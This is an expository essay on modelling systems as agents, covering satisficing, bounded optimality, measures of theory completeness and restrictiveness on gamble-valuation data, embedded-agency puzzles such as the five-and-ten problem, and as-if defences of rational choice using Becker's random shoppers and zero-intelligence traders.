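Redrawing the boundary makes sense when the model separates things that vary together, such as two copies of one program, or combines things that vary separately into one agent. Economists often combine people this way when they describe a whole population as a single "representative agent". *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) discusses an experiment in Zurich in which 179 people valued gambles. One gamble paid 20 Swiss francs with a 95% chance and otherwise nothing. On average, people said they would accept 15.16 francs for certain instead, but their answers ranged from 1 to 20. A single agent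 who values the gamble at 15.16 francs is a good model for questions about the average but useless for questions about how much people differ.

The modeller can instead treat each person as an agent with her own attitude to risk. This change repairs the model and also provides a new test of it. Einsiedler finds that expected utility theory describes the average respondent moderately well, but that a population of expected utility maximisers could not produce answers as varied as the real ones.

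When a modeller merges several agents into one, she has to say what the merged agent maximises and which options it has. For two copies of a program, this means deciding whether "one cooperates and the other defects" is an option, a question on which causal and functional decision theorists disagree. She can stipulate an answer if she only wants to predict what the pair will do, but she has to defend it if she is designing the pair.

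### Changing the objective

When a man on a diet eats the cookie in front of him, a modeller who thought he wanted to lose weight might add a preference for cookies to the model. *Reducing Agents* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that the urge to eat the cookie is not a preference, because it does not carry over from one situation to another. If there were no cookie in front of the man, he would have no urge to press a red button that teleported one from the shop into his stomach. He would also happily press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies.

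This is a thought experiment, and some dieters might press the red button, but it shows how to test a new objective. The modeller should work out what else someone with that objective would do, then check whether the dieter does it. She could also suppose that cookies become more valuable to him the closer they are. *Reducing Agents* advises against such additions, but that seems too strict. If she estimates the effect of distance using cookies on his desk, and her estimate predicts how many he eats from a cupboard, the addition is justified.

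The danger is that some objective will fit any behaviour. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, argues that evidence has refuted the claim that people maximise observable payoffs, but that nobody can refute the claim that they maximise utility, because nobody can observe utility. The second claim is irrefutable only if the modeller may let utility depend on anything, such as the date. The consistency tests for buyers can refute the claim that they maximise a utility function that depends on quantities alone.

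A modeller who changes the objective also assumes that the man's behaviour was not a mistake, as the weak chess player's missed knight moves were. If he was bad at resisting cookies, she should have kept the objective and changed her assumptions about how well he pursues it. An adviser has to know which explanation is right before she can tell him whether to keep cookies in the house.

### Satisficing

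Weakening the notion of optimality means dropping the assumption that the system finds the best option. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited time and mental capacity take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. An option is good enough if it meets the person's aspiration level.

This model is weaker than maximisation, but evidence can still refute it. Someone with a fixed aspiration level of 7 will never turn down an option worth 7.5 and later accept one worth 6.5.

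Suppose options arrive one at a time, with values spread evenly between 0 and 10. Each takes 0.2 seconds to examine, and a program's score is the value of the option it accepts minus 1 for each second spent. With an aspiration level of 8, the program examines five options on average and accepts one worth 9 on average, so its average score is 9 − 1 = 8. With a level of 5 it averages 7.1, and with 9.5 only 5.75. The best level is 8 because, when the program has an option worth 8, examining another has a 20% chance of finding something better, by 1 on average, and this expected gain of 0.2 equals the 0.2 deducted for the time.

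A modeller can therefore use satisficing in two ways. She can estimate the aspiration level from past choices, without having to claim that it is a good one. Or she can assume that the program uses the best level, which again assumes optimality, but of the stopping rule rather than the option chosen.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) judged Simon's work useful for describing real decision makers but said it gave no general account of how a limited agent should be designed, and they set out to provide one.

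### The best program for a given machine

A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take $10^{50}$ times too long. It would run out of time and lose every game. The program could work out before each move how much thinking is worthwhile, but that calculation also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

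They suggest comparing whole programs instead of moves. Let $M$ be the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs that it can run, $\mathbf{E}$ the environments it may face, and $V$ the expected utility of what happens when the program runs. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

If a machine can hold only finitely many different programs, at least one of them meets this standard, because one must do at least as well as all the rest. A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory has a best program, although nobody knows what it is.

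Russell and Subramanian prove a result for a simpler case, in which each procedure has a quality $q$ and a running time $t$, and each second of running time lowers the value of the result by $c$. The best program then runs the single procedure with the highest $q - ct$. For example, if exact search has quality 10 and takes 4 seconds, while a heuristic (a quick rule of thumb) has quality 8 and takes half a second, the heuristic is better when $c$ is greater than $4/7$.

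| Procedure | Earns | Seconds | Net if time costs 1 per second | Net on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Heuristic | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.75 |

The heuristic is best on the slower machine, even though it finds worse answers. Running both and using the better answer would net only 5.5. Exact search is best on the faster machine, and it overtakes the heuristic at 1.75 times the original speed. If time matters only because of a fixed deadline, the best procedure is the one that gives the highest quality among those that finish in time. That is the heuristic with 3 seconds and exact search with 5.

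The weaker notion, bounded optimality, explains the heuristic and predicts when a designer should replace it, whereas someone who assumed that the program always finds the best answer would have called the heuristic a failure. But weakening the notion further can make such predictions impossible. Because bounded optimality is hard to achieve for complicated programs, Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as any rival on the original machine. Exact search would match the heuristic's 7.5 on a machine 1.6 times as fast, so both procedures meet the looser standard, and a modeller can't use it to predict which one a designer will choose.

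Under bounded optimality, the designer still has to judge what is optimal, but the dispute is now over programs instead of actions. Russell and Subramanian require the designer to specify the utility function, the environments and the machine before proving anything. Their definition also compares programs in the same environments. If a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, the designer must decide whether trying out a different program means replacing the copy too. Cooperating scores higher if the copy is also replaced, while defecting scores higher if it isn't.

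### When costs can explain anything

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people. Experiments had shown that people systematically violate the rules of logic, probability and expected utility, and researchers often explained this by calling people "boundedly rational". Lieder and Griffiths object that this phrase is compatible with infinitely many mental processes unless researchers specify the limits. In their approach, the modeller states the problem a person is solving, the mental operations available to that person and what resources each one uses. The modeller then works out the best strategy, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two differ.

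Critics object that a modeller who keeps revising the costs and limits can eventually make almost any behaviour optimal. In the example above, the modeller can count either method as optimal by concluding that time costs the person more than about 0.57 per second if she uses the heuristic, and less if she uses exact search.

A second task makes the model testable. Suppose the heuristic now earns 9 and nothing else changes. Exact search is then worthwhile only if time costs less than about 0.29 per second. Someone who used the heuristic in the original task and exact search in this one cannot have had the same cost of time in both. If the modeller gives each task its own cost, the cost explains nothing, so it would be better to measure the cost separately or to change it. For example, if an experimenter raises the charge in the original task from 0.5 to 1 per second, a person with no other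 costs should switch from exact search to the heuristic.

In *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level* (2020), a reply to commentaries on their article, Lieder and Griffiths describe their approach as a methodological advance that helps researchers understand mental processes. This is a reasonable defence of the approach as a way of finding hypotheses. But if the modeller tried many sets of costs before getting a good fit, that fit is weak evidence that people make the best use of their resources.

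Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defends the order in which such modellers work. They start with an ideal agent, look for discrepancies with real behaviour, and add one limit at a time to account for them. He argues that models which attribute more rationality to people are easier to refute, so it makes sense to try them first. In the example, a model with no penalty for time predicts exact search in both tasks, so a single use of the heuristic refutes it. No single choice can refute a model in which the penalty is unknown. This supports adding limits slowly, though modellers still have to test each limit on behaviour other than the behaviour that prompted it.

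### Telling a repair from a rescue

A change to a model is a repair if it improves predictions about cases other than those that prompted it, and a rescue if it only makes the model fit those cases. Two measures from economics help distinguish repairs from rescues.

Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive prediction that a model captures:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{naive error} - \text{model's error}}{\text{naive error} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

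If the naive error is 1.0 and the lowest achievable error is 0.4, a model can reduce the error by at most 0.6. A model with an error of 0.7 reduces it by 0.3, so it is 50% complete. The lowest achievable error is usually above zero because people in the same situation behave differently.

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) evaluated two theories on 8,906 valuations of 50 gambles from the Zurich experiment. The naive prediction, that people value a gamble at its average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory reduced this only to 99.67. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people also weight probabilities unevenly, reduced it to 67.38. The paper estimated the lowest achievable error, 65.58, by predicting each valuation from the average of other valuations of the same gamble. Expected utility theory therefore achieved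 11% of the possible reduction in error, which the paper calls its completeness, and cumulative prospect theory achieved 95%.

Prospect theory is nearly complete, but a model that can fit anything would be too, so completeness alone doesn't show that it is a good repair. Restrictiveness measures how badly a model fits arbitrary data. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) generated 100 random sets of valuations for the 25 gambles that involved gains. They fitted each model to every set, divided its error by the naive prediction's error, and averaged the results to get its restrictiveness. A restrictiveness of 0 means the model fits all the random data perfectly, and 1 means it never beats the naive prediction.

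Prospect theory scored 0.29, so it was 71% complete on random data, compared with 95% on the real data. Much of its success therefore comes from its flexibility. The table compares it with simpler versions.

| Model | Restrictiveness | Completeness on random data | Completeness on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (curved value of money only) | 0.81 | 19% | 18% |
| Probability weights only (two parameters) | 0.49 | 51% | 91% |
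| Curved value of money and one weighting parameter | 0.43 | 57% | 84% |
| Full prospect theory (three parameters) | 0.29 | 71% | 95% |

Expected utility theory fits real people no better than it fits random data. The model with only probability weights does far better on real data than on random data, so the weights seem to capture something about how people choose. Adding a curved value of money improves that model's completeness by only 4 percentage points on real data but by 20 on random data, so the curve seems to mostly make the model more flexible.

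These measures can't rank two models when one is more complete and the other more restrictive, as with the full theory and the version with weights only. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) proposes a single score, which is the length of the data's shortest description under the model plus a penalty for the range of other data the model could have fitted. When he reanalysed the Zurich data this way, simpler models with probability weights scored better than the richer versions of prospect theory.

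Counting parameters is a poor substitute for such a penalty. Cueva simulated choices from a version of expected utility theory and compared that model with a much more flexible rival that also had two parameters. Two standard criteria based on the number of parameters selected the true model only 48% of the time, compared with 99% for his score.

A more demanding test is to fix the parameters before looking at the new data. Einsiedler drew parameter values for each theory from ranges based on earlier studies, and predicted the Zurich valuations without any fitting. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted. Expected utility theory, which was less complete when fitted, kept 85%. A theory in which people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes kept only 3%, so nearly all its success had come from fitting.

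Completeness can also rise because the modeller has narrowed the scope. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues tested a model of how people play unfamiliar games. In practice, it predicted that people would choose the best reply to an opponent who moves at random. The model was 68% complete in 359 games where no move was always worse than another. It was 97% complete in a different selection of 175 games, where the predicted move was much better against a random opponent than any other move. Restricting the model to games like these is a fair repair because anyone can check the condition from the payoffs before people play. Einsiedler wants theorists to state such limits in advance and to get credit only for the situations they claim to cover.

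Restrictiveness depends on a judgement about which data are conceivable. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang excluded random valuations that ranked a clearly better gamble below a worse one. When they allowed these, the restrictiveness of prospect theory rose from 0.29 to 0.35. The change is small here, but the exclusion rests on an assumption about how sensible people choose, so even this measure depends on a modest notion of optimality.

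### Dropping the agent model

Sometimes it is better to stop describing the system as an agent. *Reducing Agents* discusses another of Alexander's examples, a robot that moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser at anything sufficiently blue. It seems to want to get rid of blue things. But if someone fits a lens that inverts colours, the robot starts shooting at yellow things. It doesn't resist the fitting or correct for the lens afterwards. A modeller could call it an agent that is bad at pursuing its goal, but its program is so short that she can follow it directly and predict the robot's behaviour correctly every time.

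The case for dropping the agent model is strong when the low-level description is this simple. It is weaker for the Connect Four robot, because following its search by hand would take far too long, and weaker still for people, because nobody can read their workings the way one can read a program.

A modeller can also switch to a summary of past behaviour that doesn't mention goals. In the Zurich experiment, the average of other people's valuations predicted slightly better than prospect theory, with an error of 65.58 against 67.38. But unlike prospect theory, those averages can't give a prediction for a gamble that nobody has valued yet. An agent model may therefore be worth keeping for new situations even when a summary of past behaviour predicts better in familiar ones.

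Someone who only wants to predict what the laser robot will do can drop the agent model without deciding what is optimal. An engineer who wants the robot to keep removing blue things when it has the wrong lens has to supply that goal, because it isn't in the code. She then has to work out what the best robot for the job would do about the lens.

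## When the agent applies the model to itself

An engineer who can follow a laser robot's code can stop modeling the robot as an agent, but it is harder for a person to stop modeling herself as one while she decides what to do, because deciding requires her to think of herself as having options. Wentworth developed the abstraction-first view to describe programs from outside, and it is less clear how it helps someone who has to choose.

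### Options seen from the inside

One commenter on *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, apparently the researcher Jessica Taylor, objected that Wentworth describes agents in the third person, while the axioms of rational choice are first-personal, written for a "you" who faces options. To apply them to someone else, a modeller has to guess how that person sees the situation, including what she expects each option to lead to.

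Decision problems have the same form. In a typical one, "you" are in a room with two banknotes on the table and can take either. If the ability to take either note is part of the problem, the problem already contains an agent model. To test that model from outside, someone would first have to translate it into a description with no "you" in it. The commenter thinks attempts at this translation lead to the old puzzle about free will in a deterministic world. She suspects the translation may be impossible if physics is third-personal. She herself thinks physics is first-personal too, since we know physical things through our observations and learn what causes what by acting.

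Wentworth admired this idea but said he had mainly been trying to get rid of the first-person view. He was looking for a third-person interpretation of probability. Observed frequencies would provide one, but he thought they covered too few cases, and he did not count imaginary repetitions of a one-off event as third-personal. He had also begun looking to selection processes for a third-person basis for utility maximisation, and expected this to take months. For example, a biologist can say that squirrels behave as if they maximised their food supply because those that stored too little died out, and this explanation does not depend on how anything looks to a squirrel.

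This answer is promising for prediction but much less helpful to someone making a choice. For example, a person who learns that natural selection gave her a taste for sugar still has to decide whether to eat a slice of cake.

### The five-and-ten problem

The difficulty is greater for a program that can read its own code. Suppose a program can take either a \$5 note or a \$10 note, is designed to get as much money as possible, and has the code of its whole world, including its own. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

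This looks like a sensible design, but the program can end up taking the five. Write $A$ for the note it takes and $U$ for the money it gets. *Embedded Agency* considers the statement

$$P:\quad (A = 5 \rightarrow U = 5)\ \text{and}\ (A = 10 \rightarrow U = 0)$$

Suppose that $P$ has a proof that the program has time to find. The program will find it and take the five, because 5 is more than 0. It will get \$5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The program does not take the ten, so the second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.

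The program can work through this argument too. By Löb's theorem, a formal system of the usual kind that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$. The program therefore finds a proof of $P$ and takes the five. If it instead looked first for a proof that the ten was better, and took the ten on finding one, the same reasoning would lead it to take the ten.

*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* explains that the program's rule amounts to "if I can prove I will take \$5, then I'll take \$5", which is a fault because a proof that you will do something is not a good reason to do it.

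Yet everything the program proved is true. A modeller who recorded its choices and payments would never see it take the ten and get nothing, so her record would never contradict $P$. To find the mistake, she has to intervene by overwriting the program's output with "ten" and seeing that it gets \$10. She can repeat this test as often as she likes, but the program would have to run it on itself before making a choice it makes only once.

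### Uncertainty about one's own choice

*Embedded Agency* argues that the problem remains even if no real agent is certain what it will do. A program that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can reason the same way within that 95%. The difficulty of predicting the real world doesn't help either, because the misleading proofs can be short and don't get much longer as the world becomes more complicated.

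An agent that works with probabilities has a related difficulty. If it is certain that it won't take the ten, it can't calculate the expected payment given that it does, because that would mean dividing by zero. Soares and Fallenstein consider making the agent uncertain about its action, but call this only a partial remedy because the calculation may then pick up correlations unrelated to the action's effects. Suppose a robot takes the ten only when a wire in its arm short-circuits, and a short circuit burns the note 80% of the time. In the robot's records, taking the ten is then worth \$2 on average, so the robot keeps taking the five. If it had reached for the ten deliberately, with no short circuit, it would have got \$10.

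The same thing can happen to an agent that learns. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* concerns agents whose beliefs come from a kind of betting market. A trader in this market can bet that some action would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the action, so the trader never loses the bet and can place it again in the next round.

One fix is random exploration. If the robot takes the ten in one trial out of a hundred, it soon collects evidence that the ten pays \$10. The counterpart for agents that rely on proofs is the "chicken rule". If the agent ever proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. Proving that it won't take the ten would therefore make it take the ten, and the proof would be false, so an agent that reasons soundly never finds such a proof.

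An agent can test its model of itself by exploring, much as an observer would by experimenting, but the test can disturb what it measures. In the troll bridge problem, a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses it for a foolish reason. Suppose random tests count as foolish. An agent that has crossed only as a test will conclude that crossing is fatal and never cross deliberately, although a deliberate crossing would have been safe.

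In the comments on *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, a reader suggested that an agent could get the benefits of not knowing its own choice by using a simplified model of itself. Even a program that has read its own code could discard the details, and the simplified model would be as useful for planning as if the program had never known them. Wentworth answered that there is nothing contradictory to discard, because a model is valid only for some queries and a modeller can keep to those.

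That answer works for an observer, but an agent making the choice needs to ask, "What would I get if I took the ten?" If her code will in fact take the five, the low-level description gives her no useful answer to compare with the model's.

The reader's suggestion works well for the five-and-ten problem. If the model keeps the program's output but drops the code that produces it, the output could be either note. Taking the ten yields \$10 in this model, so the program takes it. The observer's experiment supports the model, since overwriting the output does lead to \$10. But if the world contains a copy of the program, someone has to decide whether the copy's output changes too, and causal and functional decision theorists disagree about that.

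### A robot that learns its own code

*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a post apparently also by Taylor, describes a robot that learns its code is "A", believes it can do X or Y, and does X. Later it runs A and finds that A always returns X in that situation. If the robot could have done Y, there would have to be a possible world in which A returns Y, but such a world is as impossible as one in which 2 + 2 is 5.

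One response is that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y, and that the robot was merely uncertain at the time. This makes it hard to say whether the choice was good, since the question had several possible answers before the robot worked out its choice and has none afterwards. It also leaves the robot exposed to the five-and-ten problem.

The post's preferred response is that if the robot had done Y, its code would have been different, and it would have looked inside itself and found "B". The misleading proof in the five-and-ten problem then fails, because it depends on what this particular code returns.

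A reader objected that a world in which the code is different might differ in other ways. Suppose a robot has learned over many rounds that turning left yields 10 and turning right yields 5. To evaluate turning right, it has to imagine a world that produced a robot which turns right despite this experience. Such worlds may be strange, and in some of them turning right may yield 100. The robot might then keep turning right because of a reward that exists only in an imagined world.

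The reply distinguishes two things that people call an agent's utility function: the agent's own idea of what it is maximising, and whatever function best summarises its actual policy. If a robot that thinks it maximises its payments imagines turning right, it should conclude that in the imagined case it is maximising something else or isn't a maximiser at all, rather than that turning right pays more. The robot is treating "I maximise my payments" as an agent model that may be false of itself, much as an observer would. This gives the abstraction-first view a use in a first-person problem, although the reader still expected the approach to fail and, according to the post, nobody has worked it out in detail.

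### Choosing so as to keep the model valid

Wentworth later proposed a more direct way for an agent to use the abstraction-first view. He was discussing agents that assume they will succeed and then do whatever they would most probably have done in that case. Such an agent can choose very badly. Suppose someone needs \$200 for rent and has \$25, which she can gamble for a 1 in 16 chance of the full amount. She also knows tomorrow's winning lottery numbers, but if she filled in a ticket at random she would enter them only once in a million times. If she was equally likely to try either plan, then, given that she got the money, she is 62,500 times as likely to have gambled. So she gambles, although the ticket would have been certain to win. (Assuming success repeatedly corrects this. After five rounds the lottery is narrowly ahead.)

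Wentworth suggested changing the agent's assumptions so that success means the system "abstracts into a utility-maximizing agent", rather than that it gets the most utility. Its choices would then serve both to increase utility and to keep the agent model valid. He thought the second aim would explain why an agent should act as if it were also deciding for simulations of itself. If a copy made an exception for itself, the model of all the copies as one agent would fail. He also mentioned the related aim of making sure that the physical process behind the choices is still running the intended program.

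Someone asked whether this was like virtue ethics, in which people try to be a certain kind of person, rather than utilitarianism, in which they try to produce the best results. Wentworth found the comparison interesting. It also suggests that the view now includes a norm of the kind it had set aside, because an agent that tries to keep the model valid is following a rule about what it should do.

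Whether this matters depends on why the agent wants the model to be valid. Suppose a chess program can spend some of its time checking its memory for errors. If the lost time lowers its chance of winning by 1 percentage point and the errors would have lowered it by 3, the check makes winning more likely, and the program needs no further norm to justify it. If the lost time lowers the chance by 5 points and the errors would have lowered it by 3, only a separate commitment to running the intended program could justify the check. A program with that commitment no longer does whatever is most likely to win, because it gives up some chance of winning to stay a faithful maximiser. Its designer would have to add validity to the objective and decide how much weight to give it. Wentworth was unsure whether validity belonged in the agent's utility function or in its model of the world.

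An agent may also be able to make more than one model valid. For example, two exact copies might play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If both cooperate, they fit the model "the pair gets the highest total score". If both defect, they fit "each does the best it can, given what the other does". Wentworth's conditional-independence test favours treating the copies as one agent, but it doesn't require that agent to maximise anything. To prefer the first model, the copies have to judge that 3 each is better than 1 each. That judgement is easy to accept here, but the corresponding judgement in Newcomb's problem is what the two sides dispute.

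### The traffic map

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth uses a traffic map as an example of a model that changes what it describes. If many drivers use the map to choose a quiet route, the route fills up.

Suppose that 1,000 drivers can take route A or route B, and that each route takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every 100 drivers on it. If the map shows A as the quicker route and everyone takes it, A takes 20 minutes and B takes 10, so the forecast is wrong because the drivers followed it. The same happens if the map shows B as the quicker route.

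The map's makers can solve this by having each driver's phone pick a route at random. About 500 drivers then use each route, and both routes take about 15 minutes. The number of drivers on A typically varies by about 16, which changes the journey time by less than 10 seconds. Nobody gains by ignoring the advice, because the other route is just as slow. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

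If they don't randomise, a thousand phones with the same software and data all recommend the same route. A driver who assumes that the other cars' routes are unconnected with her own is then badly wrong. If each phone makes its own random choice, her route gives her no information about anyone else's, and "about 500 cars on each route" is a good model of the traffic. *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* gives this as a general reason for agents to randomise, because it can make the details of one copy independent of those of another, so that a modeller can treat the copies as separate parts.

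| What the map shows | Time on A | Time on B | Average journey | Is the map accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is quicker | 20 | 10 | 20 | No |
| 15 minutes each, with random advice | About 15 | About 15 | About 15 | Yes |
| Only B, at 20 minutes | 10 | 20 | 20 | Yes, for B |

The last row is a map that leaves out route A. If the drivers know only what is on the map, all of them take B, and the forecast of 20 minutes is exactly right. Yet the average journey is as slow as with the false forecast. A reader of *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* had warned about self-fulfilling predictions of this kind, and inferred that the standard for ordinary maps probably can't be applied unchanged to maps that affect what they describe. The map's makers can't decide whether to include route A on accuracy alone, and also have to care how long people spend in traffic.

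Wentworth saw that the makers need an objective. He asked what the map's "utility function" is in this game and expected the answer to come from a theory of ordinary maps. A small change to the example shows why that may be hard. Suppose route B always takes 20 minutes, however many people use it. If drivers do what is best for themselves, they all take A, which then also takes 20 minutes. A forecast of 20 minutes is accurate, and nobody gains by switching. If the phones sent half the drivers to each route and they all obeyed, A would take 15 minutes and the average would fall to 17.5. A forecast of those times would also be accurate, but each driver on B could save nearly 5 minutes by switching. The makers have to decide whether to aim for the lowest average or for advice that no driver has a reason to ignore.

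Randomising has other limits. Wentworth imagines an official who checks the map and closes roads to make it wrong. Random choices protect a forecast only if the official has to act before seeing what was chosen. Making choices independent can also lower the agents' scores. If the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma each tossed a coin to decide, neither move would give any information about the other, but each copy would average 2.25 instead of the 3 it gets when both cooperate.

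### When the policy changes

Most agent models assume that the environment changes while the policy stays the same. This is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, which runs the same program every time someone switches it on. One critic argues that the agent model misleads people and machines that apply it to themselves.

Someone with ten days left to file her taxes may think it makes no difference whether she files today or tomorrow, because the person deciding tomorrow will be the same as the one deciding today. If she has a 50% chance of filing on any given day, her chance of missing the deadline is about 0.1%. But people forget things, and putting a task off can become a habit. If each delay lowers the next day's chance of filing by a fifth, her chance of missing the deadline rises to about 7%.

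This is a good warning, but it doesn't show that she has no fixed policy. A policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, so "less likely to file after each delay" is a fixed policy. Her mistake was to leave out her past delays when describing her policy.

The reader who warned about self-fulfilling maps also argued that a limited agent can't be expected to get any single decision right, only to improve over time, so a theory of agents should be about how they learn. Wentworth agreed that such a theory is needed but wanted to understand single decisions first. He pointed out that people could tell what cats want, and roughly what cats can learn, long before anyone knew about evolution. That reply is convincing for someone observing cats, but less so for an agent whose present choice will affect how it makes later ones.

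The critic's other example, a machine that alters its own hardware, is harder to fit into a fixed policy. Take the program from the earlier comparison of exact search with a quick heuristic. After the deduction for time, exact search earns 8 on a fast machine and the heuristic earns 7.75. On a machine half as fast, exact search earns 6 and the heuristic earns 7.5. Suppose the program is using exact search on the fast machine, and someone offers it 1 unit to give up half its speed.

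If the program assumes that the change won't affect how it works, it expects 8 + 1 = 9 and accepts, but it gets 6 + 1 = 7, so it should have refused. If it can also replace its own search with the heuristic, it gets 7.5 + 1 = 8.5 and is right to accept. The best answer depends on whether the program includes its own procedure among the things it can change. An observer could set this problem aside with the scope condition that nobody alters the machine, but the program can't assume that while deciding whether to alter it.

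## What follows for rational choice theory

Rational choice theorists use agent models both to explain how people, firms and governments behave and to say how people should choose. A theory can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman, 1953) opens with John Neville Keynes's warning that people often confuse the study of what is with the study of what ought to be, and make "mischievous errors" as a result.

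### As-if reasoning

Friedman's essay is best known for defending unrealistic assumptions. He argued that economists may assume people maximise, even if nobody calculates anything, as long as the predictions are accurate. His example was an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by assuming that he knows the formulas for the balls' paths, judges the angles by eye and does the sums very quickly. Nobody believes he does this, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't get much the same results in some other way.

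The argument is close to the abstraction-first view, since we stipulate the player's goal, make no claim about how he chooses his shots, and judge the model by its predictions. But he became an expert on level tables, so suppose someone tilts the table slightly and tells him the angle. A player who used the formulas would adjust on his first shot, while one who had learned by practice would probably miss for a while. Both descriptions predict the same shots on a level table, so success there doesn't tell us which to use on the tilted one.

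The philosopher Daniel Hausman made this objection to Friedman in general terms. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) reports his argument that judging theories only by their predictions leaves economists without guidance in new circumstances. Hausman compared Friedman to someone who buys a used car after a road test and refuses to look under the bonnet. A drive in June shows little about whether the car will start in January, but a mechanic who inspects the battery may be able to tell. Similarly, an economist who knows why people's choices looked optimal has a better chance of knowing where they will stop looking optimal.

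### Becker's random shoppers

One of rational choice theory's most successful predictions is that people buy less of a good when its price rises. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that this prediction does not depend on anyone being rational, by imagining shoppers who pick a random point on their budget line.

Suppose that each shopper has 100 to spend on two goods, and that the second good always costs 1. On average, a random shopper spends half her money on each good. If the first good costs $p$, her average purchase of it is

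$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{100}{p}$$

which is 50 units at a price of 1, 25 at a price of 2 and 12.5 at a price of 4. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, simulated 43 such shoppers in a spreadsheet and got averages of 42.6, 22.7 and 14.5.

Individual purchases respond to price much less consistently than average purchases do. When the price of a good falls from 2 to 1, a shopper who chooses at random has a 25% chance of buying less of it than before. Four of the 14 shoppers whose purchases Peck lists did so.

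A higher price also makes people poorer, which could explain the fall in demand by itself. To remove this effect, suppose that when the price rises from 1 to 2, each shopper gets just enough extra money to afford her old bundle. Average purchases still fall, from 50 to 37.5. Sundstrom (2014) explains that this happens because the set of affordable bundles pivots. But a shopper who had bought $x$ units now has a probability of

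$$\frac{100-x}{100+x}$$

of choosing a bundle that would have cost her less than her old one at the old prices. Since she could also have kept her old bundle, this violates GARP, the consistency axiom for buyers. Averaged over all the shoppers, the probability is about 39%. So nearly two in five of them fail the test, yet their average purchases pass it.

The average is exactly what a perfect maximiser would buy if her utility were $\sqrt{xy}$, where $x$ and $y$ are the quantities of the two goods. Peck shows that the shoppers need not choose evenly along the budget line. Whatever the distribution of the shares they spend on each good, some utility function of this general type fits the average, provided that the distribution stays the same when prices and incomes change. Peck (2006) gives a general proof that average demand slopes down. Without the condition on the distribution, average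 demand could rise with price. If shoppers with 100 to spend spent 20% of it on a good at a price of 1 and, because the good had become fashionable, 60% at a price of 2, they would buy 20 units at the lower price and 30 at the higher one.

In a passage that Fresh Economic Thinking quotes, Becker says that downward-sloping demand comes less from rational behaviour than from a general principle that also covers much irrational behaviour. Economists have used his model to support as-if reasoning, because it seems to show that they can safely assume rationality when they study markets. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* draws nearly the opposite lesson, calling the as-if defence "weak" from the standpoint of Becker's model and arguing that it has had a bad influence on the design of experiments.

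The second reading is better. If random shoppers would also buy less at higher prices, the fact that real shoppers do so is weak evidence that they are maximisers, just as a robot's moves towards its charger are weak evidence of a goal if a habit predicts them equally well. The shoppers' behaviour does show that the maximising model gives the right answer to one query, which is whether average purchases will fall.

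The two descriptions imply very different things about how well off people are. Suppose that every shopper's utility is $\sqrt{xy}$ and both goods cost 1. Shoppers who maximise buy 50 units of each and get a utility of 50. Shoppers who choose at random also buy 50 of each on average, but their average utility is only about 39. Someone who sees only the market totals can't distinguish the two groups. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer therefore use Friedman's criterion against the usual case for markets. If random choice predicts demand as well as maximising does, an economist who cares only about prediction doesn't need to assume that people maximise. But without that assumption, Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer argue, she can no longer conclude that voluntary exchange leaves people as well off as possible.

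Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer argue convincingly about what demand curves can show, but they don't establish, or claim to establish, that shoppers choose at random. Tests on individual buyers, such as the Dutch experiment with budget lines, provide evidence on that question that market totals can't.

### Zero-intelligence traders

Becker's shoppers take prices as given. The economist Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that buyers who choose at random could not explain how prices are formed. In his view, prices move towards the right level only because people deliberately revise plans that have failed.

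Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested a version of this claim by replacing the people in a laboratory market with programs that submit random bids and offers. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can call out prices at any time and trade when a bid meets an offer. Each seller had a private cost for every unit, and each buyer had a private value. They used 12 traders and five patterns of supply and demand.

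The simplest programs picked a random whole-number price from 1 to 200. A second type also picked random prices, but never ones that would lose money, so a seller asked for something between its cost and 200, and a buyer offered no more than the unit was worth to it. Sunder (2023) says in *The importance of structural rationality* that this strategy took a single line of code, with no memory, learning or attempt to maximise. The third group were graduate business students.

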